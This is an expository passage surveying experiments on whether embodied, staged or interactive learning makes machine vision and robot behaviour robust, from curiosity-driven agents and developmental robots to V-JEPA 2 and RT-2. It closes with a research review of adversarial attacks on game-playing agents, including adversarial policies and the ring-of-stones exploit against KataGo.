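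Agents need variety in training as much as static classifiers do. Hill and colleagues taught agents to obey instructions such as "find something that is not a box". Agents trained on six objects were right only 40% of the time when the instruction named a new object, so they tended to walk to the object they should have avoided. Agents trained on 100 objects were right 78% of the time.

### Exploring a maze out of curiosity

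Clay, König and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Concept Mapping*, came closer to a yoked control. Their agent explored a simulated tower of rooms and doors and received no reward for making progress. A second network predicted what the agent would see next and inferred from two successive views which action had come between them. The agent received a reward whenever this network was wrong. If the agent stayed in one room, the predictions became accurate and the rewards stopped, so it learned to go through doors and on to new floors.

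Two other networks learned without acting, from pictures that an agent had collected in the tower. Both had the same design as the agent's network up to an internal layer of 256 units. One was an autoencoder, which learns to compress each picture and then rebuild it. The other learned from labels to identify the kinds of door and other objects.

This control is only partly yoked, because the pictures came from an agent that had already finished learning, and the watching networks received them in random order with no record of the agent's actions. The three networks also had different goals. If the agent learned something the others did not, the reason could be its choice of views, their order, its knowledge of its own actions, or the task of predicting what comes next. A third watcher that made the same predictions from recordings of the agent's whole training would have removed most of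 this uncertainty.

On average, only 8 of the 256 units in the agent's internal layer were active for any one picture, far fewer than in the other two networks. Clay and colleagues used this selectivity to teach the names of things from very few examples. For instance, they took five pictures of a door that leads to the next level, noted which pairs of units were active together, and kept the ten strongest pairs. In one new picture, six of those pairs were active. Weighted by their strength, they added up to 0.66 out of a possible 1, above the threshold, so the method classified the picture as a door.

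Clay and colleagues report that their method can work from a single labelled example. That would be useful, but the result concerns how quickly names can be learned, not robustness. They begin by describing how adversarial examples and misleading textures make static classifiers fail, but they tested their agent on views of the same tower it had explored.

### Hiding a tomato

In *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay*, Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues (2019) used a richer task. Their agents played cache, a form of hide-and-seek with objects, in realistic simulated homes. One agent explores and hides an object, such as a tomato, in a drawer or behind a television, and a second agent looks for it. The researchers then froze the part of the network that processes single pictures and trained new output layers on top of it for three tasks with real photographs.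 They did the same with four other networks.

| How the network first learned | Recognising the type of scene (higher is better) | Error in judging distance (lower is better) | Finding walkable floor (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding and seeking objects | 19.6 | 0.311 | 0.523 |
| Navigating simulated homes | 6.3 | 0.377 | 0.408 |
| Rebuilding pictures of simulated homes | 9.2 | 0.408 | 0.366 |
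| Naming objects in simulated homes | 2.3 | 0.390 | 0.317 |
| Naming objects in ImageNet photographs | 41.1 | 0.270 | 0.605 |

The network trained by playing hide-and-seek did better than networks that learned from simulated homes in any other way. The network trained on ImageNet did better still, especially at recognising scenes, but the test used photographs, which it had also trained on. On simulated images, the hide-and-seek network matched or beat the ImageNet network.

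The navigating agent also acted, but it was worse at recognising scenes than the network that only reconstructed images. It was better at judging distance and finding the floor, which fits the earlier argument that acting mainly corrects the mistakes that interfere with an agent's task.

How the hide-and-seek agent learned to see also complicates the result. Rewards from the game were too weak and noisy to train the picture-processing part well. Weihs and colleagues therefore stored the views before and after each action and trained that part separately, for example to predict the later view from the earlier one and the action. Because this step uses a recording, a yoked learner with the same views and actions could do it equally well. The good results may therefore depend more on varied handling of objects than on control over that handling.

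The researchers also adapted tests from infant studies, using the network's memory component. When the agent had moved one object into or behind another, a simple classifier could identify which of the two had happened from the network's memory in 71.5% of cases, compared with 63.4% for the next best network. It could locate a hidden object along its path in 64% of cases, against 59.6%. Agents that had seen an object and then turned away had about 8% higher odds of turning back towards it than agents that had not seen it. These effects are mostly small. The tests used rooms and objects that the classifier had not trained on, which is a fair test of generalisation, but the pictures had no noise, odd lighting or other damage.

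### Pulling the object into place

An agent can also make recognition easier by changing the scene. Zieba and Bongard (2015), in *An Embodied Approach for Evolving Robust Visual Classifiers*, simulated a robot with two jointed arms that had to tell a large cylinder from a small one. It could sense either the angles of its four joints or the readings of four eyes. Each eye averaged the distances along nine rays, so the robot's visual input was just four numbers.

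An evolutionary search set each robot's connections by trying many slightly different networks and building on the better ones. Some robots had only sight throughout. Others started with joint angles and changed to sight, either abruptly halfway through or gradually. Every robot had the same number of practice runs for a given set of training positions. They all then had to rely on sight with cylinders at 78 positions.

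Joint angles give a robot no information about a cylinder until an arm touches it, so robots that started with joint angles as input tended to close their arms. This pulled the cylinder to about the same spot wherever it had been. Many robots kept doing this after they switched to vision, so they saw the cylinder in a familiar place. Robots that had vision from the start often left the cylinder where it was and memorised how it looked from the training positions.

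In the experiment where starting with joint angles helped most consistently, robots with only sight had an average error of 0.36, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Robots that had changed senses had average errors between 0.24 and 0.28. Across nine sets of training positions and four ways of changing senses, the robots that changed did significantly better in 15 of 36 comparisons and significantly worse in one.

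The robots had equal amounts of practice and were tested on new positions, which is a modest distribution shift. But the experiment compares two sequences of senses rather than acting with watching, since the robots with only sight could also move their arms. Without a group that received joint angles and sight in shuffled order, it can't show that the sequence mattered. The solution also depends on having arms, so a robot that recognises a cylinder by first pulling it into place would be no better at recognising one in a photograph.

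### Recordings that include the movement

Jochen Triesch's group in Frankfurt has studied what a network gains from seeing objects handled when it doesn't control the handling. Researchers usually train a network without labels by cropping or recolouring a picture and teaching the network that both versions show the same thing. In *Time to Augment Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2023), Arthur Aubret, Triesch and colleagues instead paired successive views from while a person or simulated agent handled an object. Seeing objects turned in three dimensions greatly improved the network's learning of categories, and seeing them against changing backgrounds helped it ignore backgrounds. Both mechanisms are part of the theoretical case for acting, but they worked even when the network only received the views.

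A year later, in *Self-Supervised Visual Learning from Interactions with Objects*, Aubret, Céline Teulière and Triesch added a record of the movement. For each pair of views in four collections of video, they calculated the action that linked them, such as a turn of the object, and trained the network to relate this action to the change in the picture. Networks trained this way recognised categories better than those trained with earlier methods. This comes close to a test that has not yet been done with head-camera recordings of children, in which only one of two learners receives information about movement. The result suggests that such information helps even a learner that does not control the movement.

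In more recent work on toddlers' active gaze, the group cropped each head-camera picture to the part the toddler was looking at and trained networks on the crops. Networks learned to recognise toys across viewpoints better from toddlers' gaze than from adults', mostly because toddlers look for longer at objects they are holding. In 2025, Zhengyang Yu, Triesch and colleagues reported in *Simulated Cortical Magnification Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* that imitating the eye's sharp centre and blurred edges also helps. One reason seems to be that the object then takes up more of the picture, so an engineer could get some of the benefit by cropping.

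Penn State's *Children's visual experience may hold key to better computer vision training* describes a related experiment that used the camera's position instead of the handling of objects. The researchers moved a camera through simulated homes roughly as a child might walk, and recorded its location for each picture. Their method uses these locations to recognise when two pictures show the same thing from different viewpoints, while the ordinary method often treats such pictures as unrelated. The new method scored 99.35% at recognising rooms in a simulated apartment, an improvement of 14.99%. The ordinary method must therefore have scored about 84% if the improvement is in percentage points, or about 86% if it is relative.

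Both methods learned from the same simulated homes, so the gain probably came from knowing the camera's position. A walking robot would have this information, but so would a camera with a motion sensor. Telling rooms apart in one apartment also falls short of testing robustness.

### Robots that count

In robots that learn numbers, the benefit of a body changes with the amount of training data. *A Developmental Neuro-Robotics Approach for Boosting the Recognition of Handwritten Digits* (Di Nuovo, 2020) used the body of iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Each digit had its own finger position, such as three raised fingers for a 3. The network first learned which finger position belonged to which digit. It then learned to predict the finger position from a picture of a handwritten digit, and used that prediction to help name the digit.

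One of the two controls learned from pictures alone. The other had an extra output too, but it only named the digit a second time. The table gives the percentage of new digits each network got right after 20 passes through the training pictures, averaged over 21 repetitions.

| Training pictures | Pictures alone | Second naming output | Finger positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 82.0 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
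| 1,024 | 92.9 | 93.5 | 94.0 |
| 3,200 | 96.8 | 96.6 | 96.8 |
| 60,000 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.1 |

The fingers helped when there were few training pictures and made no difference with 3,200 or more. Even with few pictures, about half of the gain also appeared in the network with the second naming output, which did not involve fingers. The robot also did not learn by acting. Its finger positions were a fixed code for each digit, and they worked as a more informative label because the code for 3 resembles the code for 4 more than the code for 9. Di Nuovo tested only ordinary handwritten digits, so the results apply to learning from little data and don't show whether fingers help with blurred or noisy digits.

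Six years later, Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi (2026), in *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, reported a much larger advantage. A robot arm with a camera on its wrist visited up to ten balls in turn. At each step, a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, received the camera picture and two joint angles. It had to predict the arm's next position and, at the end, give the number of balls. With only 94 training sequences, it gave the correct number 96.8% of the time, compared with 60.6% for a network that received only the last picture.

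Part of that gap comes from the choice of control. Both networks started from ImageNet training, which helped the recurrent one and harmed the other. The best watching network had no ImageNet training and scored 77.9%, so the gap between the best networks of each kind is 19 points instead of 36. With all 946 training sequences, that gap shrinks to 2.4 points, much as in the digit study.

The researchers then paired each sequence with the joint angles from a different sequence. Accuracy hardly changed (96.6%), although the network became worse at predicting the arm's position. Shangguan and colleagues cite earlier robot work in which mismatched movement signals also helped. They conclude that having to predict movement usefully structures the network's learning, whatever the movements are.

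A simpler explanation is that the recurrent network may have counted steps rather than balls. A sequence with seven balls has exactly seven steps, so a network with a memory could give the right number without looking at the balls. Neither of the watching networks could do this, because one saw only the final picture and the other averaged the features of all the pictures, which discards how many there were. Step-counting would also explain why the joint angles could be wrong without doing harm. The recurrent network did seem to focus on the balls, which is some evidence against this explanation, but it may have needed to look at them to predict where the arm would go. A recurrent network that receives only the pictures would help test the explanation, but the experiment didn't include one. Giving every sequence the same number of steps would be another test.

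The arm followed a preset route, so even here the learner did not choose its actions. The study included a shuffled control for the order of the lessons. Random order gave 96.8%, small numbers first 94.7%, and large numbers first 94.1%. This is weak evidence against teaching in stages, because the order restarted with every pass through the data, returning the network to the first lesson each time.

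### First-person video against web photographs

Robot learning offers a more direct test of robustness, because robots have to cope with new lamps, tablecloths and clutter. Many robots use a visual encoder, a network that turns camera images into features for the rest of the system. Researchers often train the encoder on a large collection of images, freeze it, and then train a small controller on its output for a particular task. Some groups have trained encoders on first-person video of people cooking, cleaning or repairing things, because footage of hands at work seemed more useful for robots than photographs from the web.

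In 2023, Kaylee Burns and colleagues tested this in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* They compared 15 encoders on ten simulated tasks, then changed the lighting or textures in the scene or added distracting objects. Encoders designed for handling objects were not reliably more robust than encoders trained on standard image collections. Among vision transformers, robustness depended most on whether the network's attention followed the outlines of objects, even without training to find them. This predicted success under the changed conditions better than shape bias did, which is another reason not to treat shape bias as a measure of robustness.

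The 15 encoders differed in design and training method as well as in their training pictures, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of first-person video. In *An Unbiased Look at Datasets for Visuo-Motor Pre-Training* (2023), Sudeep Dasari and colleagues made a more even comparison by concentrating on the choice of training pictures. They found that ImageNet and other traditional collections were surprisingly competitive with first-person video, and that the kind of picture mattered more than the number. They also found that success in common simulated tests poorly predicted success with a real robot. That is a problem for most of the experiments in this section, though Burns and colleagues used a real two-armed robot to confirm their finding about outlines.

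Arjun Majumdar and colleagues were more positive about first-person video in *Where Are We in the Search for an Artificial Visual Cortex for Embodied Intelligence?* (2023). They combined over 4,000 hours of it with ImageNet and tested the resulting encoders on 17 tasks that included walking, navigating and handling objects. Their largest encoder did better on average than earlier ones, but it wasn't the best at every task, and adding more varied data didn't always help. Because the encoder learned from both the video and ImageNet, its success doesn't show which was more useful. The main tests measured how well robots completed tasks, not how much worse they did when the lighting or background changed.

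None of these encoders chose what to look at during training, so the results don't test whether an agent would gain from collecting its own data. They do count against the idea that footage of people acting is enough to make vision robust. Web photographs also involve some active choice, since a photographer has usually walked up to the subject and centered it in the frame.

How training pictures frame objects seems to matter. In *A Data-Centric Revisit of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Robot Learning*, Xin Wen and colleagues reported in 2025 that some of the best methods for learning without labels do worse when the pictures show whole scenes instead of single objects. First-person and robot footage consists mostly of such scenes. The researchers designed a method that learns to pick out objects on its own, which made this footage more useful. Better learning methods may therefore be needed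 before anyone can judge how much useful information ordinary footage of action contains.

Encoders trained on web pictures have not solved the problem for robots either. In *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short* (2025), Nikolaos Tsagkas and colleagues found that robots with pretrained encoders often failed after even minor changes to the scene. The robots did better when the researchers added a small module that learns from the robot's task which parts of the picture to use.

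## Agents that act and also learn in stages

The proposal to imitate infants recommends a learner that both acts and goes through stages. Engineers have built such learners since the 1980s and have mostly judged them by how well they move, such as whether a robot can reach a toy, walk to a light or tidy a kitchen. Many of these tasks need some vision, but a robot can get better at them without seeing any better.

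### A program that finds out what its hand does

Gary Drescher, a computer scientist at MIT, turned Piaget's schemes into a working program called the schema mechanism. Each schema is a rule made up of a context, an action and an expected result. Drescher (1987), in *A Mechanism for Early Piagetian Learning*, sketched how the program might acquire object permanence, as infants do, and he gave the full account in a 1991 book, *Made-Up Minds*. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), a review of work inspired by Piaget, says that Drescher concentrated on the first five substages of the sensorimotor stage and presumed that the same mechanism would work for later ones.

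The program controls a simulated robot on a seven-by-seven grid. The robot has a body, one hand and a movable gaze. It can take ten actions and receives about 140 yes-or-no signals, such as whether something is touching the left side of its hand. It starts with no information about which signals go with which actions. Ramstad (1993), in *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined*, rebuilt the program from Drescher's descriptions and explains how it learns to grasp. The counts in this example are invented.

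1. The program starts with a schema that contains only the action "grasp", without a context or a result.
2. It counts which signals turn on more often after a grasp than after other actions. "Holding something" turns on after 12 of 100 grasps and after none of 900 other actions, so the program adds a new schema: grasp, and the hand will be holding something.
3. The new schema is right only 12% of the time. The program therefore looks for a signal that was on before the successes and off before the failures. With something touching the fingers, 12 of 15 grasps worked, and without it, none of 85 did. The program adds a more specific schema: if something touches the fingers, grasp, and the hand will be holding it.
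4. Some grasps still fail because the thing at the fingers is the robot's own body, which it can't pick up. In 16 of Ramstad's 20 runs, the program also learned to use textures that distinguish objects it can grasp from the body.

These steps happen in order without anyone scheduling them, because the program can't look for the conditions that make a result likely until it has found that result.

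The program can also create new signals. Suppose a toy moves between four places but stays in each for a long time. A robot that looks at one place will see the toy there only about a quarter of the time, but if it saw the toy there a moment ago, it will probably see it there again. The program then creates a signal that means "looking there now would show the toy". This signal can stay on while the robot looks elsewhere, which is a simple form of object permanence.

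Ramstad's runs reproduced 11 of the 12 kinds of schema into which he had sorted Drescher's results. He had left out the part of the program that pursues goals, and his robot chose its actions at random. This suggests that most of what the program learned did not depend on choosing actions well. A yoked copy that received a log of every action and signal would learn just as well, because it would make the same counts and build the same schemas. It would fail without the record of actions, because it would have nothing to attribute changes in the signals to.

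The robot received error-free signals indicating that an object was in a certain square or had a certain detail, so it never had to recognise anything in a picture. *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (2026) notes that the schema mechanism is easy to implement only in symbolic systems, which work with ready-made descriptions like these. Drescher's program therefore skips the difficult part of machine vision, which is producing such descriptions from a noisy camera image.

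### An iCub that frees its joints in order

Law, Shaw and colleagues (2014) applied similar ideas to a real robot, the iCub, in *A psychology based approach for longitudinal development in cognitive robotics*. They used 15 of its 53 movable joints and began with most of these locked. The researchers set most of the order in which groups of joints were unlocked, but the robot unlocked each new group only when it had become good enough at using the previous one.

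| Part | When it could start to learn | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | At once | 20 minutes |
| Neck | When the robot controlled its eyes well enough | 40 minutes |
| Arms | When it controlled its gaze well enough, but not while the waist was learning | 90 minutes |
| Waist | When it controlled its gaze well enough, but not while the arms were learning | 20 minutes |

The robot gained control of its body in roughly the same order as newborn babies, from the head downwards. It had no task, but attended to whatever was newest, made a movement, and repeated the movement if it seemed to change something. The researchers report that it went from random movements to picking up objects and moving them about in less than four hours, though it learned the early stages of reaching in simulation to avoid damage.

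Law and colleagues tested whether the timing mattered by unlocking the neck at different points in an hour of learning. The robot learned most about moving its head when they unlocked the neck 10 to 20 minutes after the eyes. When they unlocked both at once, the robot still learned little about moving its head until it had partly learned to move its eyes. The same order therefore appeared without a lock, but learning was slower. Waiting too long to unlock the neck also limited head learning, because less time remained for it.

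Moving the head in turn helped the eyes learn. When a single object stayed still in front of the robot, the eyes learned to look at only about half of the places they could have covered, because a larger eye movement would have lost sight of the object. Once the head could move, the object appeared in new parts of the view, and coverage rose to about 80%. As the theoretical case predicts, the robot's own movement varied what it saw, even though the scene itself had very little variety.

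In another comparison, Law and colleagues removed early stages from a simulated robot's training. In the full training, the robot first moved its arms blindly for ten minutes inside a model of a womb and recorded the positions in which it touched the wall. Later, it looked at its hand in those positions and learned how small arm movements moved the hand. When the fully trained robot reached for 24 targets, its hand travelled 7.5% further than a straight line. The excess was 49.5% without the positions from the first stage, and 79.5% without the stage of looking at its hand as well. Because the comparison removed the early stages instead of moving them to another point in training, it shows that the experience was useful but doesn't show that it had to come first.

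The robot also stored schemas of Drescher's kind. Eighteen seconds into one session, it touched a green object and recorded a rule for touching a green object at that spot. At 50 seconds, it generalised this to an object of any colour in any place, and within three minutes it had similar rules for grasping and carrying. In simulation, a robot that generalised but had no stages produced 19,244 schemas, while one that generalised and had stages produced 227. Stages evidently reduce the number of possibilities a robot has to consider. But it is risky to generalise to every colour from touches of one green object, and the researchers had deliberately made generalising easy so that the robot would learn quickly. Their tests covered gaze, reaching and the number of rules, so they don't show whether the robot would recognise the object in poor light.

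### Robots that grow legs

The clearest experiment on changing bodies also tested robustness, though not in vision. In *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior*, Bongard (2011) simulated robots with four or six legs that had to reach a light 20 metres away, and used an evolutionary search to adjust their controllers. The main version had four phases, and the search moved to the next one whenever a robot reached the light.

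- In the first phase, a robot started each attempt without legs, moving like an eel, and grew them over the whole attempt.
- In the second, it had finished growing after two-thirds of the attempt.
- In the third, it had finished after one-third.
- In the fourth, it had upright legs from the start.

Bongard compared this with four alternatives. In one, the robots had upright legs throughout. In two others, they always had legs but held them flat at first, then raised them during each attempt in one version and only between phases in the other. In the last, legs appeared and lengthened only between phases. He ran 100 searches for each combination of two kinds of robot, five versions and five light positions, making 5,000 in total.

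Growing legs during each attempt produced a successful upright robot sooner than having legs throughout. Six-legged robots showed this benefit at every position of the light, but four-legged robots showed it only at the hardest one. Growing between phases made the task harder than not growing at all. Bongard explains that a controller adapted to one body suddenly received different signals from the next and lost most of its ability. When the body changed during every attempt, the controller had already handled every intermediate shape.

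Bongard measured robustness by rerunning each successful controller for the final, upright body 100 times with small random disturbances and calculating how much performance it lost. Controllers whose ancestors had gone through the right kind of growth lost less. He suspects that they tolerated the disturbances better because they had to work with a wider range of relations between movement and sensation.

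If Bongard is right, the order of the bodies might matter for speed but not for robustness, because a robot given the same bodies in random order would encounter an equally wide range of relations. He tried other schedules and found that the search went badly when robots had no legs in the first phase and switched suddenly to the adult body in the second. But he didn't test a shuffled order, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of growing up from the benefit of having had many bodies. The robots had light sensors, not cameras, and their robustness was to disturbances while walking.

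In *How morphological development can guide evolution*, Kriegman, Cheney and Bongard (2018) let the bodies and controllers of simulated robots change during their lifetimes. Evolution found bodies that worked well even when the controller changed. Some of a robot's robustness may therefore come from its shape, and that part would not help it interpret camera images. They also say that development helps evolution only "under the right conditions".

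Other experiments have tried to establish those conditions. Luc Berthouze and Max Lungarella taught a small humanoid robot to swing. In early work, it learned more efficiently when some joints were locked at first and freed later. In 2004, they disturbed the swinging and found that locking and freeing the joints once was no longer enough. The robot did best when the joints were alternately locked and freed, which is closer to mixing the stages than to a single progression. Martín Naya-Varela, Andrés Faíña and Richard Duro wrote in 2020 that results from robots with growing bodies were inconsistent, and that these robots sometimes learned less well than robots with fixed bodies. In related experiments, they taught robots with four, six and eight legs to walk, and growth seemed to help more as the task got harder. Bongard's results show a similar pattern, so simple tasks may not reveal the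 benefit.

### Curiosity without a timetable

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner left both the order and the timing to the robot. In 2007, they put a robot dog on a baby's play mat with a toy it could bite and another it could hit. The robot could turn its head, bite and bash. It tried to predict the result of each action, sorted its experiences into groups of similar situations, and measured how quickly its errors were falling in each group. It then preferred actions from the group where

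learning progress = earlier average error − recent average error

was largest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error for biting has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, while the error for a toy that moves at random has stayed at 0.8 and the error for looking at a blank wall has stayed at 0.02. Learning progress is 0.2 for biting and zero for the other two, so the robot bites. When it can predict the results of biting, progress there stops too, and it moves on.

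The robot's behaviour went through recognisable stages. It started with unfocused movements, then concentrated on single actions regardless of what was in front of it, and eventually bit the toy that could be bitten and hit the one that could be hit. The details varied from run to run, but the general order was similar. Like Thelen and Smith's account of reaching, this result shows that stages can come from one unchanging process.

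Choosing one's own actions should also matter most in learning driven by curiosity. The usual comparison is with a robot that explores at random, which shows whether good choices help. A yoked robot, which receives the curious robot's experience without choosing any actions, would show whether the learner has to make the choices itself or whether one curious robot could collect useful experience for many others. Shuffling the episodes of biting, bashing and looking before replaying them would test whether their order matters. The robot dog sensed only a few simple signals, such as whether an object was in view, so it had little chance to learn to see better.

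### Rewards that arrive late, then often

Junseok Park, Byoung-Tak Zhang and colleagues changed the feedback their agents received during training, instead of the body or the task. In *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they argued that toddlers first explore freely with little feedback and later pursue goals with much more feedback. Their agents first received a reward only for reaching a goal, and later also received small rewards for getting closer to it.

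The extra rewards have to be designed so that they don't change what the best behaviour is. Each situation gets a score, and the agent receives the rise or loses the fall:

extra reward = score of the new situation − score of the old situation

If the score is minus the distance to the goal in metres, the agent earns 1 point for walking from 5 metres away to 4 and loses 1 point for walking back. Going round in circles earns nothing overall, so the agent can't collect rewards without making progress. (The full formula also multiplies the new score by a discount, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.)

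Agents given rare rewards first and frequent rewards later learned faster and succeeded more often than agents on other schedules, including only rare rewards, only frequent rewards, and frequent rewards first. The tasks included moving a robot arm and navigating simulated rooms from a first-person view. A 2025 follow-up, *From Sparse to Dense*, compared this work with classic experiments in which rats that had first wandered freely through a maze later learned the route to food quickly.

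This schedule starts with rare rewards, which are harder to learn from, so it goes against the usual advice to start with what is easy. It did better than the reversed order, which is some evidence that order matters for a learner that acts, although a better control would be a learner whose two kinds of reward alternated at random. The researchers also report that the switch led the networks to parameter values where small changes do little harm to performance, which often goes with better generalisation. But reaching a goal depends on exploration and planning as well as sight, so a higher score doesn't mean that the agent recognises things more robustly.

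### Watching first and moving second

Many current robots also learn in stages, though their designers usually chose the order because the web has vast amounts of video, pictures and text, while recordings of robots are scarce and expensive.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), the video model that scored near chance on the test of intuitive physics, first learned from more than a million hours of web video. Its designers then froze the part that processes video and used less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm to train a second network, which predicts how an action will change the first network's internal features of the scene. For each task, the robot is given a picture of the desired result. It uses the second network to predict the outcomes of many possible actions, performs the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture, then looks again and repeats the process.

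The designers tested it on arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. It moved a cup to a new place in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%, compared with 15% and 10% for Octo, an earlier robot model. When the task was only to grasp the box, it succeeded in 25% of attempts. These are good results for so little robot data. But the robot was sensitive to the position of the camera, and the designers had to try several positions by hand to find one that worked well. This is a clear weakness in an area where embodied training is supposed to help, whereas a person who moves to another chair can still pick up a cup.

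V-JEPA 2 also begins to act only after it has finished learning. People controlled the robot arms in the recordings, and the network received the views together with the actions, so it is a yoked learner with a full record of movement.

Vision-language-action models follow a similar sequence. They are first trained on pictures and text from the web, then learn to output movements, mostly from demonstrations by people. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) learned its movements from demonstrations recorded on 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. It succeeded about 62% of the time with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1, which learned from the same demonstrations without the web training. During the robot stage, continuing to mix in web data worked better than using robot data alone, probably because it reduced forgetting. A partial mixture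 was therefore better than a strict sequence, much as blurred pictures helped in the image experiments without being confined to an early stage.

The company Physical Intelligence extended the mixture with π0.5 (2025), a model for wheeled robots with arms. Its training data included about 400 hours of recordings from such robots in roughly 100 homes, but nearly 98% of the examples in its first stage came from elsewhere, including other kinds of robot and the web. The robots could then clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, though they made mistakes. As the number of training homes approached 100, the model performed nearly as well as one trained in the test home itself. Leaving out the web data mainly hurt the robots' ability to handle unfamiliar kinds of object. Both findings suggest that robustness came from variety in the data, and neither requires the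 learner to have chosen its own actions.

Some of these models have since added a stage in which they act. Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6, from late 2025, learns from demonstrations and then from its own attempts, with people stepping in to correct it. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this training more than doubled successes per hour. The gain shows that a robot can get better at a task by practising it, which is different from learning to see in new conditions.

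In walking robots, the order of the stages can be essential. Popular Science's *Why DARPA wants its robots to think like kids* describes the US defence programme on machine common sense and shows a four-legged robot trained with RMA, a method with two stages in simulation. The controller first learns to walk while receiving facts such as the slipperiness of the ground and the weight on the robot's back. A second network then learns to estimate the effect of these facts from the robot's recent movements, because a real robot can't measure them directly. The second stage learns to copy an output of the first, so their order can't be reversed. RMA makes walking more robust, but the original version had no camera.

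Large models that do not control robots are now also trained in stages, first on fixed collections of text and pictures and then by reinforcement learning in interactive tasks, such as writing a program and running it. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well such models cope with unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so they have to find out the rules by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best score rose from 0.50% at its release in March 2026 to 62.7% in September on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This is a large improvement in learning by trial within a game, but the scores do not measure visual robustness, because the games consist of simple coloured grids and the models have no body, although their moves change what they see next. The scores also do not show how much the interactive stage contributed, since the models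 improved in other ways too.

### Does any study fill the cell?

No experiment described here combines a yoked control, a shuffled control and a test on changed pictures. Bongard's experiment has many learners, several orders of growth and a measure of robustness, but no camera. RT-2 and π0.5 have cameras and were tested in unfamiliar rooms, but their robots learned from people's choices rather than their own, and mixing the data often worked better than keeping the stages separate. The toddler-inspired agents come closest to combining action and vision, and their designers also tested the rewards in reverse order. That experiment already runs in simulation, so it would be a modest addition to include a yoked copy of the agents, a version with randomly alternating rewards, and a test of object recognition under noise and new viewpoints.

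## How trained agents hold up under change and attack

Agents that learned by acting have usually failed when researchers altered what they see, trained opponents to beat them, rearranged the levels of their games or moved their cameras. This suggests that acting alone doesn't make vision robust, although few of these tests isolate the effect of acting and some don't involve vision at all. Other researchers have asked whether a trained agent can protect itself from a misleading picture by moving to get another view.

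### Game players with altered screens

The earliest tests used agents that had learned to play Atari video games from the screen image, gathering their own training data through the actions they chose. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) raises the possibility that gathering their own data would make some agents harder to fool. In four games, small changes to the image, designed with full knowledge of the network, worsened the play of agents trained by each of three methods, though agents from two of the methods were less affected. Changes designed for one agent also tended to worsen the play of others that had learned the same game.

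Kos (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found that changes designed to mislead an agent were about ten times as effective as random noise. Learning by acting therefore didn't remove this weakness, which static image classifiers also have. It might still have reduced the weakness, but showing that would require comparing the agent with a yoked learner, trained on the same screens without choosing the actions.

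### A goalkeeper that falls over

An attacker can rarely alter what a robot's sensors report, but can easily do something odd in front of the robot. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of attack on simulated robots playing two-player games, including a penalty shoot-out and sumo wrestling. Researchers at OpenAI had trained the players for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues then trained new opponents against the finished players for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many.

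In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, and the new one won 86%. The new blocker never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. In the shoot-out, the new goalkeeper also stayed on the ground, wriggling, and made no attempt to stop the ball.

A blocker that lay still or moved at random won less than 1% of the time, so unusual behavior alone didn't explain the runner's losses. When the researchers hid the new blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the games, so the blocker hadn't been winning by getting in the way. Hiding a normal blocker's position made the runner worse, as one would expect.

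The attack worked better against some players than others. A sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so the new opponent knelt in the middle of the ring instead. One of three wrestlers fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the kneeling opponent, but against the other two, this opponent did worse than normal opponents. Four-legged players were also much harder to beat. They have fewer joints for an opponent to pose in strange ways, but they are more stable too, so the experiment can't show which of these differences protected them.

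Training the runner further against the new blocker cut that blocker's wins to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against a normal one. Mixing both kinds of opponent in training reduced the forgetting. Gleave and colleagues then made the attack adaptive by training another blocker against each improved runner. These blockers won at least as often as the first had, but by tripping the runner. Tripping is a more ordinary way to win, so the extra training may have fixed the original confusion.

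These players had acted for a very long time, and their training had elements of staging, because their opponents improved as they did and they received extra rewards early on. That wasn't enough to make them robust. However, they received the exact positions of their own and their opponent's joints rather than camera images, so the result is about how a learner responds to what it perceives, and only indirectly about machine vision.

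### Go programs and a ring of stones

In a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Gleave said his team had not yet attacked a state-of-the-art player. He expected the best Go programs to be harder to beat because they look several moves ahead, so an attacker has to fool them even when they can see the consequences of a mistake.

Two years later, Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a free Go program that plays better than any person. The opponent eventually won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo was looking far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level, yet amateurs could beat it. It led KataGo to build a ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late. A strong amateur learned the strategy and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help during play.

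In 2024, Tom Tseng, Gleave and colleagues tested three defences for KataGo: extra training on positions that contained such rings, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and replacing its usual kind of network with a vision transformer. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but new opponents trained against the defended programs still beat all of them, mostly with variations on the ring.

Gleave told Filan that some researchers he respects expect adversarial examples to disappear once networks match people's accuracy on natural images. The Go program KataGo gives a reason to doubt this, because it played far better than people on average and still lost to a trick that a person could spot. Go programs receive an exact description of the board, so errors in perception can't explain their mistakes.

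### Running past the coin

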